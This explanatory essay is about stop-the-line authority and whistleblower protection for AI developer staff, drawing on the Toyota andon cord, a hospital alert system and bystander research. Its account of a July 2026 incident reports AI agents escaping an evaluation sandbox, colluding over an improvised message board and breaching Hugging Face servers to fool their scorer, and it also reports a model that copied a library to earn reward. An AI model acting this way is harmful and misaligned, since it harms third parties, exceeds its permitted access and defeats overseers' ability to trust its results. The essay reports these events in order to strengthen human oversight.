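# Stop-the-line authority and whistleblower protection for AI development staff

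## What an employee who sees a danger can do

Stop-the-line authority lets an employee halt a shared process, not only their own work, without prior permission. The best-known example is the cord a Toyota assembly worker pulls to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. Whistleblower protection consists of laws, contracts and company policies that shield a person from punishment for disclosing wrongdoing or danger. Both are much older than the AI industry, but AI companies and lawmakers have begun to adapt them for the people who build and test AI models.

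AI development staff know things that outsiders don't. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, does most of its work out of public view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where outsiders lack information, and it recommends whistleblower protection as one way to learn more than developers choose to publish. The Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that US law imposes no broad duty on developers to reveal dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. When such behaviour turns up in a test, only a handful of staff may know of it, and others may not find out unless one of them tells someone.

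### Where a danger first appears

Developers build a model in stages, and different people work most closely on each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection, which can take thousands of chips weeks or months. The engineers monitoring the run see periodic test scores, so they are the first to notice if the model is becoming more capable than anyone planned. They learn little about how it will behave, because it is not yet carrying out tasks.

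Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and finish jobs. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (usually automatic) scores the attempt, and behaviour that scores well becomes more frequent. The researchers who write the tasks are the most likely to spot trouble at this stage, provided they also read the transcripts. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described a model that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The model exploited a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and was rewarded for it. A chart of scores would show this as a success, so a researcher would have to read the transcript to see that the training had rewarded cheating.

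Evaluation measures what the model can do and how it behaves, often with safeguards switched off so that the result reflects its full ability. The first people to see a danger at this stage are the evaluation staff, the security staff who monitor the computers and sometimes invited outsiders. Internal deployment comes next, when the company uses the model itself, before or without public release, and its own engineers are the first users. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of an Axios story, reported in November 2026 that staff at both companies feared their new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely. Few outsiders could have judged whether they were right, since they did not have the models.

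After release, customers and independent researchers can also find problems, so employees lose most of their head start in finding them. In practice the stages overlap, since companies test models during training. Some models are never released to the public.

### From a word with a manager to resignation

Most concerns begin with a remark to a colleague or manager, and many go no further. This takes little effort and is often enough. But it doesn't oblige anyone to act. The manager may forget it, disagree, or lack the power to do anything, and there may be no record of the conversation.

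A formal channel is a route the company has set up for reporting concerns, such as a hotline, a compliance office or a board committee. It differs from a conversation with a manager because a named recipient is responsible for recording the concern and looking into it. An email to the chief executive is still an informal complaint, even if the chief executive may be far more powerful than the person who answers the hotline, because nobody has committed to answering it.

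Both of these are forms of speech. An employee can also act, most mildly by refusing the task. In some circumstances the law gives workers a right to refuse dangerous work, but the work can still go on, since a manager may assign the same evaluation to a colleague.

Halting a shared process stops everyone else's work too, so companies are more careful about granting this power. An engineer who declines to launch a training run has refused a task, whereas one who shuts down a run that forty colleagues depend on has used stop-the-line authority, or exceeded their own authority. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that a means of stopping is an institution as much as a device, because someone has to decide who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator, where the danger is visible and anyone may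 press the button without asking. Even so, at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

Telling a regulator takes the matter outside the company, to a body that may have powers to inspect, fine or prohibit. People often call this step and the ones after it whistleblowing, but the term is usually defined more broadly, as disclosure by a present or former insider of wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. That includes a report to a board committee but not a complaint to a colleague who can do nothing. The law protects only some whistleblowing. A protected disclosure is a report whose content, recipient and author all meet the conditions of a particular law, so a true and important warning can fail to qualify because of any one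 of the three.

An employee who goes public, through a journalist, an open letter or a post, gives up control over who learns of the danger. A regulator can keep the details confidential, while a newspaper's readers include competitors and anyone who might misuse them. But going public can also reach people the company cannot overrule, such as legislators, customers and investors.

Resignation comes last because the employee cannot easily reverse it, although on its own it is one of the weaker options. It doesn't disclose the danger or stop the work, and the employee can no longer see what happens next. Its effect comes from what accompanies it, usually a public explanation. A former employee can still be a whistleblower, but their knowledge becomes more outdated each month.

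Employees don't have to take these steps in order. Someone who sees a test going wrong at two in the morning may need to halt it before telling a manager.

### Authority to halt and protection for speaking

A company can grant stop-the-line authority without whistleblower protection, or the reverse. One company might let any engineer pause a training run but leave the engineer's manager free to penalize them for the lost week at the next pay review. Another might forbid all retaliation, meaning harm done to an employee because they raised a concern, but let only two executives pause a run. A run could then continue even after staff had safely reported a danger.

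Stop-the-line authority matters in the minutes or hours when a process is running, while whistleblower protection usually matters later, when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone and the parties dispute the reason. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes such a dispute between OpenAI and three former safety employees in October 2026. Neither the authority nor the protection obliges management to listen to an employee's concerns. They do affect each other, since people who expect punishment will be slow to use their formal authority.

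### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. In its test, ExploitGym, a model receives software with a known weakness and must break in and retrieve a string of characters as proof. The models ran as agents, acting through software tools over many steps, in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products. A research model for internal use only did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, did the rest.

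Starting on 8 July, agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised process to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines.

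Hugging Face's automated monitoring flagged the intrusion, and its staff stopped it by closing the security hole and replacing the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and stated that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on the company's own infrastructure. On 20 July they found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a week after the attack had ended.

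Two reports on 26 August revised the earlier account of the attack. OpenAI had invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised on the package server. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. They had worked out within hours how to produce the required strings, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

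The three researchers investigated the agents, not the company. They spent six days on site and covered only the dates OpenAI set, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's own detection and response were outside their scope, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's report and press accounts to learn what its employees saw and decided.

OpenAI's report traces the behaviour back to training runs in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. This was the earliest known chance for a person to raise a concern or ask for a halt, and perhaps the most valuable, because the research model was still in training. OpenAI later found that training rewards had reinforced some of the conduct the model displayed in July, so a pause in May might have changed the model as well as contained it. In its report, OpenAI did not name the team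 or disclose whom the team told or whether anyone proposed stopping the run.

On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The people on duty had therefore diagnosed the activity correctly, and evidently could have considered a halt. It is not public whether they could have ordered one themselves or only recommended it, or what standard they applied. A halt might not have prevented the break-in, which came from later runs through a different flaw. It would have done so only if it had led someone to ask what the agents were doing.

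The server failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July after a two-day halt. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board or what it meant at that time, although one team had seen such activity in May and responders had identified the board in June. The most important decision was whether to restart the tests, and OpenAI has not said in its report who made it or whether anyone objected. Rules for restarting are generally scarce. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from five jurisdictions and found none that fully explained when a halted system may resume.

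From 8 to 19 July, as far as is known, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack, so no employee could have used any of the options. The power to halt is of little use without monitoring to alert staff to the danger.

Two employees had complained about the monitoring. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), they emailed top executives months before the incident, and the executives replied that the tests had to move ahead quickly for the models to come out on time. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes a response from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them. It is unclear whether the two employees also tried those channels, or whether they had any connection to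 the team that saw the agents' behaviour in May. Unlike the alarm of 27 June, their complaint was about a general practice, so there was no single run to stop, and they lacked a recipient with a duty to respond.

Going to a regulator would have been an uncertain step because the United States had no general reporting duty to invoke, and Europe's rules may not cover the research model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The question also applies to other companies, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

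OpenAI has since reversed the presumption that applied on 27 June. It now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if a severe alert pages them and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping everything may still take longer than deciding to. In July OpenAI reported that the whole family of research models had been shut down by the 23rd, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on the 29th. The company is building tools to halt evaluations across all its systems at once, and it has promised to clarify "decision rights", meaning who may pause, isolate or restart a system. The August report did not name who would hold these rights.

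## Why people who see danger wait, and what a fire alarm changes

People with the right to halt a process may still hesitate, even when they can see the danger. Fear of punishment explains some of this, but people also wait when nobody could punish them. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which a room filled with smoke.

### The smoke experiment of 1968

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat with two actors told to seem unconcerned, and others sat in groups of three real participants. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those with the actors responded only 10% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when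 the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

If three students had each acted independently at the lone student's rate, someone would have responded in about 98% of groups. Only three of the eight groups had anyone respond. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very wide.

One common explanation for such results is diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness believes there is an emergency but expects somebody else to deal with it. Another is that people read each other's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. According to Katja Grace (2021), a researcher who studies the future of AI, Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation. Yudkowsky adds that people want to avoid the embarrassment of looking panicky, so they all pretend to be calm while glancing at one another.

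Diffusion of responsibility explains the smoke room rather poorly, because a student who believed there was a fire and left the reporting to others would still have had a reason to get out. It better explains inaction when an alert reaches forty engineers at separate desks, who can't see each other's faces but may each assume that a colleague is handling it. A manager can fix that by naming one person to respond, but this helps much less if that person has concluded from everyone else's calm that nothing is wrong.

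Yudkowsky wrote that he had read several replications and variations, and that the bystander effect was unmistakable. But Perez cites a 2020 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who watched security-camera recordings from several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. The findings are compatible because a fight is easy to recognise, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. Having more onlookers also helps when people can see what is happening. If each of ten onlookers has a one-in-five chance of stepping in, at least one will do so about 89% of the time. An odd result in an AI test is probably more like the smoke than the fight.

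### The unused button at Davis station

The escalator death near Boston in February 2026 is harder to explain by ambiguity alone. Shortly before five in the morning, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. A marked stop button was within reach of passersby. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before someone called emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

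Perez notes that two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on. They had evidently seen that he was in trouble and were willing to touch a stranger to help, yet they didn't press the stop button. Perhaps they never noticed it, or didn't think it was theirs to press. Stopping an escalator suddenly can also injure other riders.

After the video came out in May, the transit authority put notices on station screens to show riders where the stop buttons are, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*. On 31 July an escalator at the same station caught a woman's clothing, and this time a bystander pressed the button (Axios, 2026). The woman hurt her hand, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The notices may have made the difference, but it may have mattered more that the bystander was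 riding just ahead of her. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the button as they approach an escalator, so they don't have to search for it in an emergency.

### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will come

Yudkowsky points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, because most alarms are false. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will leave when they hear an alarm. He infers that only the fear of looking foolish had held them back, not doubt about the fire. An alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too, which is called common knowledge. In this sense, a fire alarm is any public signal that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act.

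Yudkowsky opposed the view that research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could wait until AGI was closer. Anyone who holds this view needs some later event as a signal to start, and he argued that no such event would come.

He first argued that experts are bad at judging how far away a breakthrough is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Most people in a field judge even worse, because they know less than the leading group. Researchers also tend to judge what is possible by how hard their work feels with current tools, but better tools may make that work easy within a few years.

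Yudkowsky suspected that many confident forecasts had no model behind them. At a conference where most of a panel had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a score of 80 to 90% on the Winograd schemas, a test of how well a program works out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, researchers had raised the best score from 50–60% to about 70%.

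He also argued that people can explain away any milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess had been easier than they thought. Finally, leading researchers had said they would be convinced that AGI was near when they knew how to build it with the tools they had, no longer found their work difficult, or were impressed by an AI's general intelligence in conversation. He thought that by the time any of these came true, AGI would be very close or already built.

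These premises support the claim that every sign will be open to dispute. They give less support to the conclusion that people will therefore remain stuck, because disputed evidence can still persuade a growing number of people.

### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that alarms fix this or that people need them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm also ringing, the person on their own got up to investigate, while those surrounded by actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved readily once a person in a vest told them to leave. These cases undermine the common-knowledge account, because if people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure that the others will find it reasonable to leave this time.

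She thinks alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep. They give a cautious person a reason to leave besides their own judgement, and in schools and dormitories, someone in authority will be annoyed if you stay. People can also commit in advance to leaving when the alarm sounds, when making that commitment doesn't look fearful. Her evidence is informal and comes mainly from films, a month of Twitter posts and her own experience.

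Without an alarm, Grace argues, concern usually builds in steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and each makes it less awkward for the next person to act. Concern about the ozone layer grew this way. Small groups of scientists were already investigating before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. Worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, also began with a few people and met opposition from other scientists throughout.

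Much of the disagreement is about time. Grace concedes that this process isn't obviously adequate for AI. It can work over years, as it did for the ozone layer, but the attack on Hugging Face was over within days.

### "Pacing the Frontier" as a test

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that attack, employees of competing AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Perez reports 1,293 signatories, though the count changed as people signed. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone.

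They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they left the mechanisms undefined, as the Center for American Progress, a think tank, observed.

Some signatories wanted their signatures to create common knowledge. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the signatories' comments from the first day. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to create common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination would become possible once people at labs in China and the United States saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

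In this respect the statement acted somewhat like a fire alarm. The chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, so an employee who brought up slowing down could no longer seem eccentric. Signing took less courage than a typical warning from staff, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the company had helped shape the wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, for reasons that are not public.

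Most staff had not signed the open letter on the day it was published. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a count from that day of about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, based on workforce numbers from LinkedIn. A count that early is weak evidence of what the rest believed.

The statement differed from an alarm mainly in telling nobody to act at once. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he believed the current pace was not yet dangerous. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. thezvi considers this breadth a strength because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risks were. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that the signatories had understated a risk to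 civilisation. Because of the softer wording, a reader could learn that many insiders were worried, but not whether they thought it was time to act.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints on capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. The statement may have made this easier, but the Hugging Face attack may have too. Altman credited the attack, not his employees' appeal, with forcing OpenAI to pause model training that summer.

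Common knowledge may also achieve less among companies than it does in a burning building. A person in a fire is better off outside whatever the others do, so removing the embarrassment of leaving can be enough to get them out. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. If every company would slow down as long as the others did, knowing this about each other might be enough. But if each would prefer to race ahead while the others slowed, they face what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma, and they also need a way to verify and enforce any agreement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the labs wanted government-backed rules for this reason.

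### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

Grace points out that people build fire alarms. They can decide long before any fire how much smoke should set one off and who must then leave, and they don't look frightened for doing so. A test threshold could work the same way for AI staff. If a developer has agreed that a certain score requires a halt, an evaluator who reports that score is following a procedure and doesn't have to defend their own sense of alarm.

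*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for AI developers to pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The statement did not specify how dangerous is sufficient, and people who support pausing in principle are likely to disagree about the threshold.

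Companies have since published thresholds that require a halt, but people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed one. After the Hugging Face attack, several outside experts thought that OpenAI might have reached the "critical" level in its own policy, at which it had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Nolan reported that OpenAI did not confirm this. An employee who agreed with the experts would have had to argue from ambiguous evidence, much like a student in the smoke-filled room.

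A rule can avoid some of this by specifying what happens while people are unsure. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. Such a rule only works if false alarms are fairly rare. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so often in quick succession that by the last alarm she was hardly worried about fire. Practice may help too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms largely because schools have drilled them since childhood.

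A trigger can only cover dangers that someone foresaw and chose to measure. A capability score would probably not have revealed the message board that an OpenAI team saw an agent using in May 2026. Anyone on that team who wanted to stop the training run would have had to argue for it based on their own judgement.

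## The Toyota andon cord

A Toyota assembly worker who thinks something is wrong can call for help by pulling the andon cord, a rope above the line, without having to persuade anyone to halt the line. Some plants now use a button instead. Workers can use the cord for anything abnormal, including a badly fitted part or a worker who has fallen behind, whereas the stop-work rules of hazardous industries apply only to danger.

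### From the loom to the assembly line

The cord is one application of jidoka, the principle that work stops when something abnormal appears. Toyota traces the principle to the loom inventor Sakichi Toyoda. A power loom that keeps running after a thread breaks produces damaged cloth. According to Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka*, Toyoda completed a loom in 1897 that stopped automatically when the weft, the crosswise thread, broke or ran out. He also invented a device that did the same for the lengthwise threads. These devices reduced waste and let one operator run several looms, because nobody had to keep watching each one. The Japan Patent Office records that he later sold the rights to a more advanced loom, from 1924, and that the money helped to found Toyota Motor.

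A loom can detect a broken thread because its designer knew exactly what to look for. Toyota still holds that people must first do a job by hand until they can tell normal from abnormal work, and only then build that detection into a machine. In much of car assembly no sensor can detect the faults, so workers have to notice them and pull the cord, which takes the place of the loom's automatic stop.

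### What happens after a pull

鈴木 (2019), in *操業開始から11年目のトヨタ自動車ケンタッキー工場（TMMK）*, describes a 1999 visit to Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, where workers on one line had 55 seconds for each car. If a bolt won't tighten, the worker pulls the cord, a tune plays, and a lamp with the station's number lights up on an overhead board. (*Andon* is Japanese for lamp.) The line keeps moving while a team leader, who looks after four or five workers, reads the number and hurries over.

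The leader has 5 to 30 seconds before the car reaches the fixed position, the point where one complete work cycle ends, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. If the leader and the worker fix the bolt in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise the line stops at the fixed position, when the other workers have also just finished a step. Interrupting them halfway through could lead them to make mistakes of their own.

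Even then, only part of the line stops. Toyota divides its assembly lines into segments and keeps cars between them as a buffer, so the next segment can keep running for some minutes. In Kentucky, the buffers held one to four cars in some places and eight to fourteen in others, depending on how often the neighbouring segments stopped. Restarting also takes time because workers have to get back in sync, like cars moving off one by one at a green light.

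Pulling the cord first calls for help, and stops the line only if the help isn't enough. People who borrow the idea often miss this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the cord as a model for letting junior staff halt AI training, but describes a pull as an automatic stop.

Fixing the bolt doesn't explain why it failed. If the cause was a damaged batch, the next forty cars may have the same problem. Toyota therefore teaches its leaders to ask "why" several times rather than settle for the first answer, which is often that somebody was careless. Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024) describes the method. The search for a cause can go on long after the line is moving again.

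### How often a pull stops the line

Counts of pulls at the Kentucky plant differ widely. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) discusses a 2007 BBC report that gave about 2,000 a week. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites the plant's virtual tour for a figure of 5,000 a day, or two and a half pulls per car. The two counts may come from different years or cover different parts of the plant. Neither includes how many times the line stopped.

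The line's running time still gives an upper estimate of how many pulls stopped it. Toyota staff told 鈴木 that the assembly line ran for 96–97% of the time they intended. Over two shifts of seven and a half hours, that leaves about 27 to 36 minutes lost each day. The plant had two assembly lines, so the BBC's figure works out at roughly 200 pulls per line per day. If a typical stop lost a minute of production, fewer than one pull in five can have reduced the line's output. On the virtual tour's figure, it would be nearer one in seventy. These estimates are rough because they combine data from different years, and they leave out short stops that a buffer absorbed. But they fit Liker and Meier's account, in which leaders solve most problems before the line has to stop.

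### NUMMI, Van Nuys and Dearborn

General Motors (GM) used to have the opposite rule. According to a transcript of the radio programme This American Life, quoted by inks, everyone at GM knew that the line must never stop. The theory was that workers didn't want to work and would stop it whenever they could. Hundreds of misassembled cars sat in the lots outside, waiting for repair.

In 1984 GM and Toyota opened a joint venture called NUMMI at a former GM plant in Fremont, California. Lean Blog (2010) recounts that the plant reopened with mainly the same workers but new managers and Toyota's system, and quickly became a success. This is good evidence that the workers had not caused the old plant's problems, but weaker evidence that the cord helped, because so much else changed at the same time. The workers had also seen the old plant close, which may have made them more willing to try something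 new.

Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* disputes the success, arguing that Toyota's methods at NUMMI cut jobs into smaller, more repetitive pieces and put workers under more stress. Both accounts could be true, since a plant can build better cars and still be a hard place to work. For example, the lamp a worker lights to call for help also shows everyone which station has fallen behind.

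GM then tried to introduce the system at its plant in Van Nuys, also in California, and failed. Larry Spiegel, whom GM sent there from NUMMI, recalled in the same programme that too many people were convinced they didn't need to change. The Van Nuys workers had not been on the trips to Japan that helped win over their colleagues in Fremont.

Ford is the clearest case of a company whose factory had the cords but hardly used them. In 2007, workers at its new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, were pulling the cord twice a week, while Toyota's workers in Kentucky were pulling theirs 2,000 times a week. The BBC attributed Ford's low number to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker later told Lean Blog that Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and had created team leaders to answer the pulls. He said Ford's finance department then told the plant that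 it would be compared with a sister plant that had no such leaders, and that the role might be cut if it didn't prove its value. Liker thinks the system would have worked with more time, though he can't prove it.

### Patient Safety Alerts at Virginia Mason

In 2002 executives from Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, visited a Toyota plant in Japan. Cathie Furman, a nurse and senior vice president, saw a worker stop the line and noticed that the people who came running weren't angry. She thought a nurse who did the same would get yelled at. A survey the hospital began that year found that most employees expected to be punished or fired if they reported their own mistakes, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*. Error reports typically sat on a shelf for months.

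That autumn the hospital introduced the Patient Safety Alert. Any employee could call one, and an executive had to drop everything and respond. Some staff feared that errors were so common that work would never restart. That didn't happen, partly because most alerts don't stop any work. About 1% are "red", meaning a serious or life-threatening event. Another 8% are "orange" and often involve several departments. The rest are "yellow" and can be as minor as an out-of-date tuna sandwich.

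At first only significant events qualified, and people spent so long arguing over what was significant that they delayed the repairs. In February 2005 the hospital began to accept any concern about a patient's safety. An executive who disagreed with an alert could dismiss it only if Furman agreed, and if she was unsure, the question went to the chief executive.

One early case did much to convince the staff. A nurse saw that a cancer patient had not had two tests required before chemotherapy, but the doctor told her to start anyway. She called the chief of cancer services, who told the doctor that the nurse was right. The doctor then phoned the nurse and berated her. When she reported this, the chief called an alert on the doctor, and the hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated. Senior executives thanked the nurse in person.

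But the system didn't prevent the death of Mary McClinton. In November 2004 a technician put antiseptic in a syringe labelled as dye, and a radiologist injected it into her. She died 19 days later. The two liquids looked the same because the hospital had recently replaced a brown antiseptic with a clear one. Some staff had seen the set-up before and wondered whether it was safe, but took it no further. In a memo that Smerd (2007) quotes, the hospital admitted that many people had known of the hazard and of a simple way to prevent it. They could have called an alert at any time in the previous two years. Like the students in the smoke-filled room, they may have been reassured by everyone else's calm. The hospital now puts this antiseptic on a swab stick, so nobody can draw it into a syringe.

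The total number of alerts passed 15,000 in about 2010 and 50,000 in September 2014, which implies roughly 150 a month in the early years and 700 later. By the end of 2014 the average was 879 a month, against a goal of 1,000, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. Some of this growth must reflect the wider definition of 2005.

It is harder to tell whether patients became safer. Liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015, and 80% of staff who answered a 2013 survey agreed that people speak up freely about risks to patients. These are the hospital's own figures, with no comparison hospital, and they don't measure injuries. The hospital had also begun to apologise promptly after errors and to cover patients' extra costs. Furman believes that most patients who sue want an apology and a promise that the same thing won't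 happen to anyone else, so the apologies alone could explain part of the fall in claims. *Making cars and making health care*, a critical review in an Australian medical journal, expresses doubt that factory methods improve patient safety at all.

### The conditions for a working cord

If a pull takes one minute of the team leader's time and an uncaught defect takes two hours to repair, the company gains from a pull whenever the worker's suspicion has better than a 1 in 120 chance of being right. In general, a pull is worthwhile if that chance is greater than the time the pull takes divided by the time needed to repair the missed defect. Here, the company should want its workers to pull on quite weak suspicions, and should expect most pulls to be false alarms.

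This only works if a stop disrupts little and is easy to reverse. If each pull lost an hour of production, the worker would need to be more than 50% sure there was a problem. Toyota's segments, buffers and fixed positions all limit the disruption, and a stopped line can resume from the same point. Without these features, managers would have good reason to discourage pulls.

The consequences for the worker also matter. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) points out that a worker who pulls the cord draws attention at once, while a worker who lets a defect pass may never hear of it again. If workers are scolded for false alarms, keeping quiet is sensible. The team leader's response matters most when a worker who has been wrong twice in a row pulls the cord again. Making it a duty to pull the cord also helps, because then nobody has to justify doing so.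 Gary Convis, the first American to head a Toyota vehicle plant in North America, told visitors that he expected only two things of his workers: "Come to work, and pull the cord" (Bodek, 2013, *Come to Work, But Don’t Pull the Cord*). Virginia Mason likewise treats reporting as an obligation.

When a worker pulls the cord, someone who knows what to do also has to come quickly. Liker and Meier advise companies not to introduce the cord until they have people who can respond to it. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) relays a warning against giving team leaders production work just because no lamp is lit, since they then can't respond when one is. Toyota itself made a similar mistake when it abolished the post of team leader at its Japanese plants in the 1990s, and it restored the post in the following decade. Lean Blog also describes hospitals where a call to "stop the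 line" goes to an email inbox, or to a phone that sometimes switches to voicemail.

None of this helps if the worker can't see the defect. In 1999 inspectors in Kentucky found 1.2 to 1.5 faults in each finished car, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 at Toyota's Tsutsumi plant in Japan. The typical faults were forgotten steps and wrongly fitted parts, which the worker responsible has usually not noticed. Design faults are even harder for the worker to see. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota faced a crisis over accelerator pedals that stuck or were trapped by floor mats. Quality Digest's *The Invisible Andon Cord* (2014) treats this as a failure of responsibility before production. A worker who fitted one of these pedals correctly would have had no reason to pull the cord.

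Finally, there must be a rule for restarting work, or the pressure to resume will fall on whoever stopped it. On the assembly line, work resumes only when the leader and the worker have dealt with the problem. Virginia Mason needed a more formal rule because executives sometimes wanted to close an alert before the safety staff thought the problem was solved. Since January 2007, the executive responsible for a red alert has had to present it to a committee of the hospital's board, and only the board can close it. The committee sometimes rejects the executive's plan and asks for more work.

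### What the number of pulls can tell a manager

Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's production system, said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. Two pulls a week at Dearborn almost certainly meant that workers were letting problems pass, since Ford is very unlikely to have had a thousandth as many problems as Toyota. A manager who saw only the number of pulls might have mistaken it for a good sign.

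A high number is ambiguous too, because it can mean that workers trust the system or that the process is so unstable that team leaders can't keep up. When Virginia Mason disclosed McClinton's death, the Seattle Times reported that the hospital had recorded more "adverse events" over three years than three other large hospitals in the city. A state official told the paper that Virginia Mason was generally more conscientious about reporting them.

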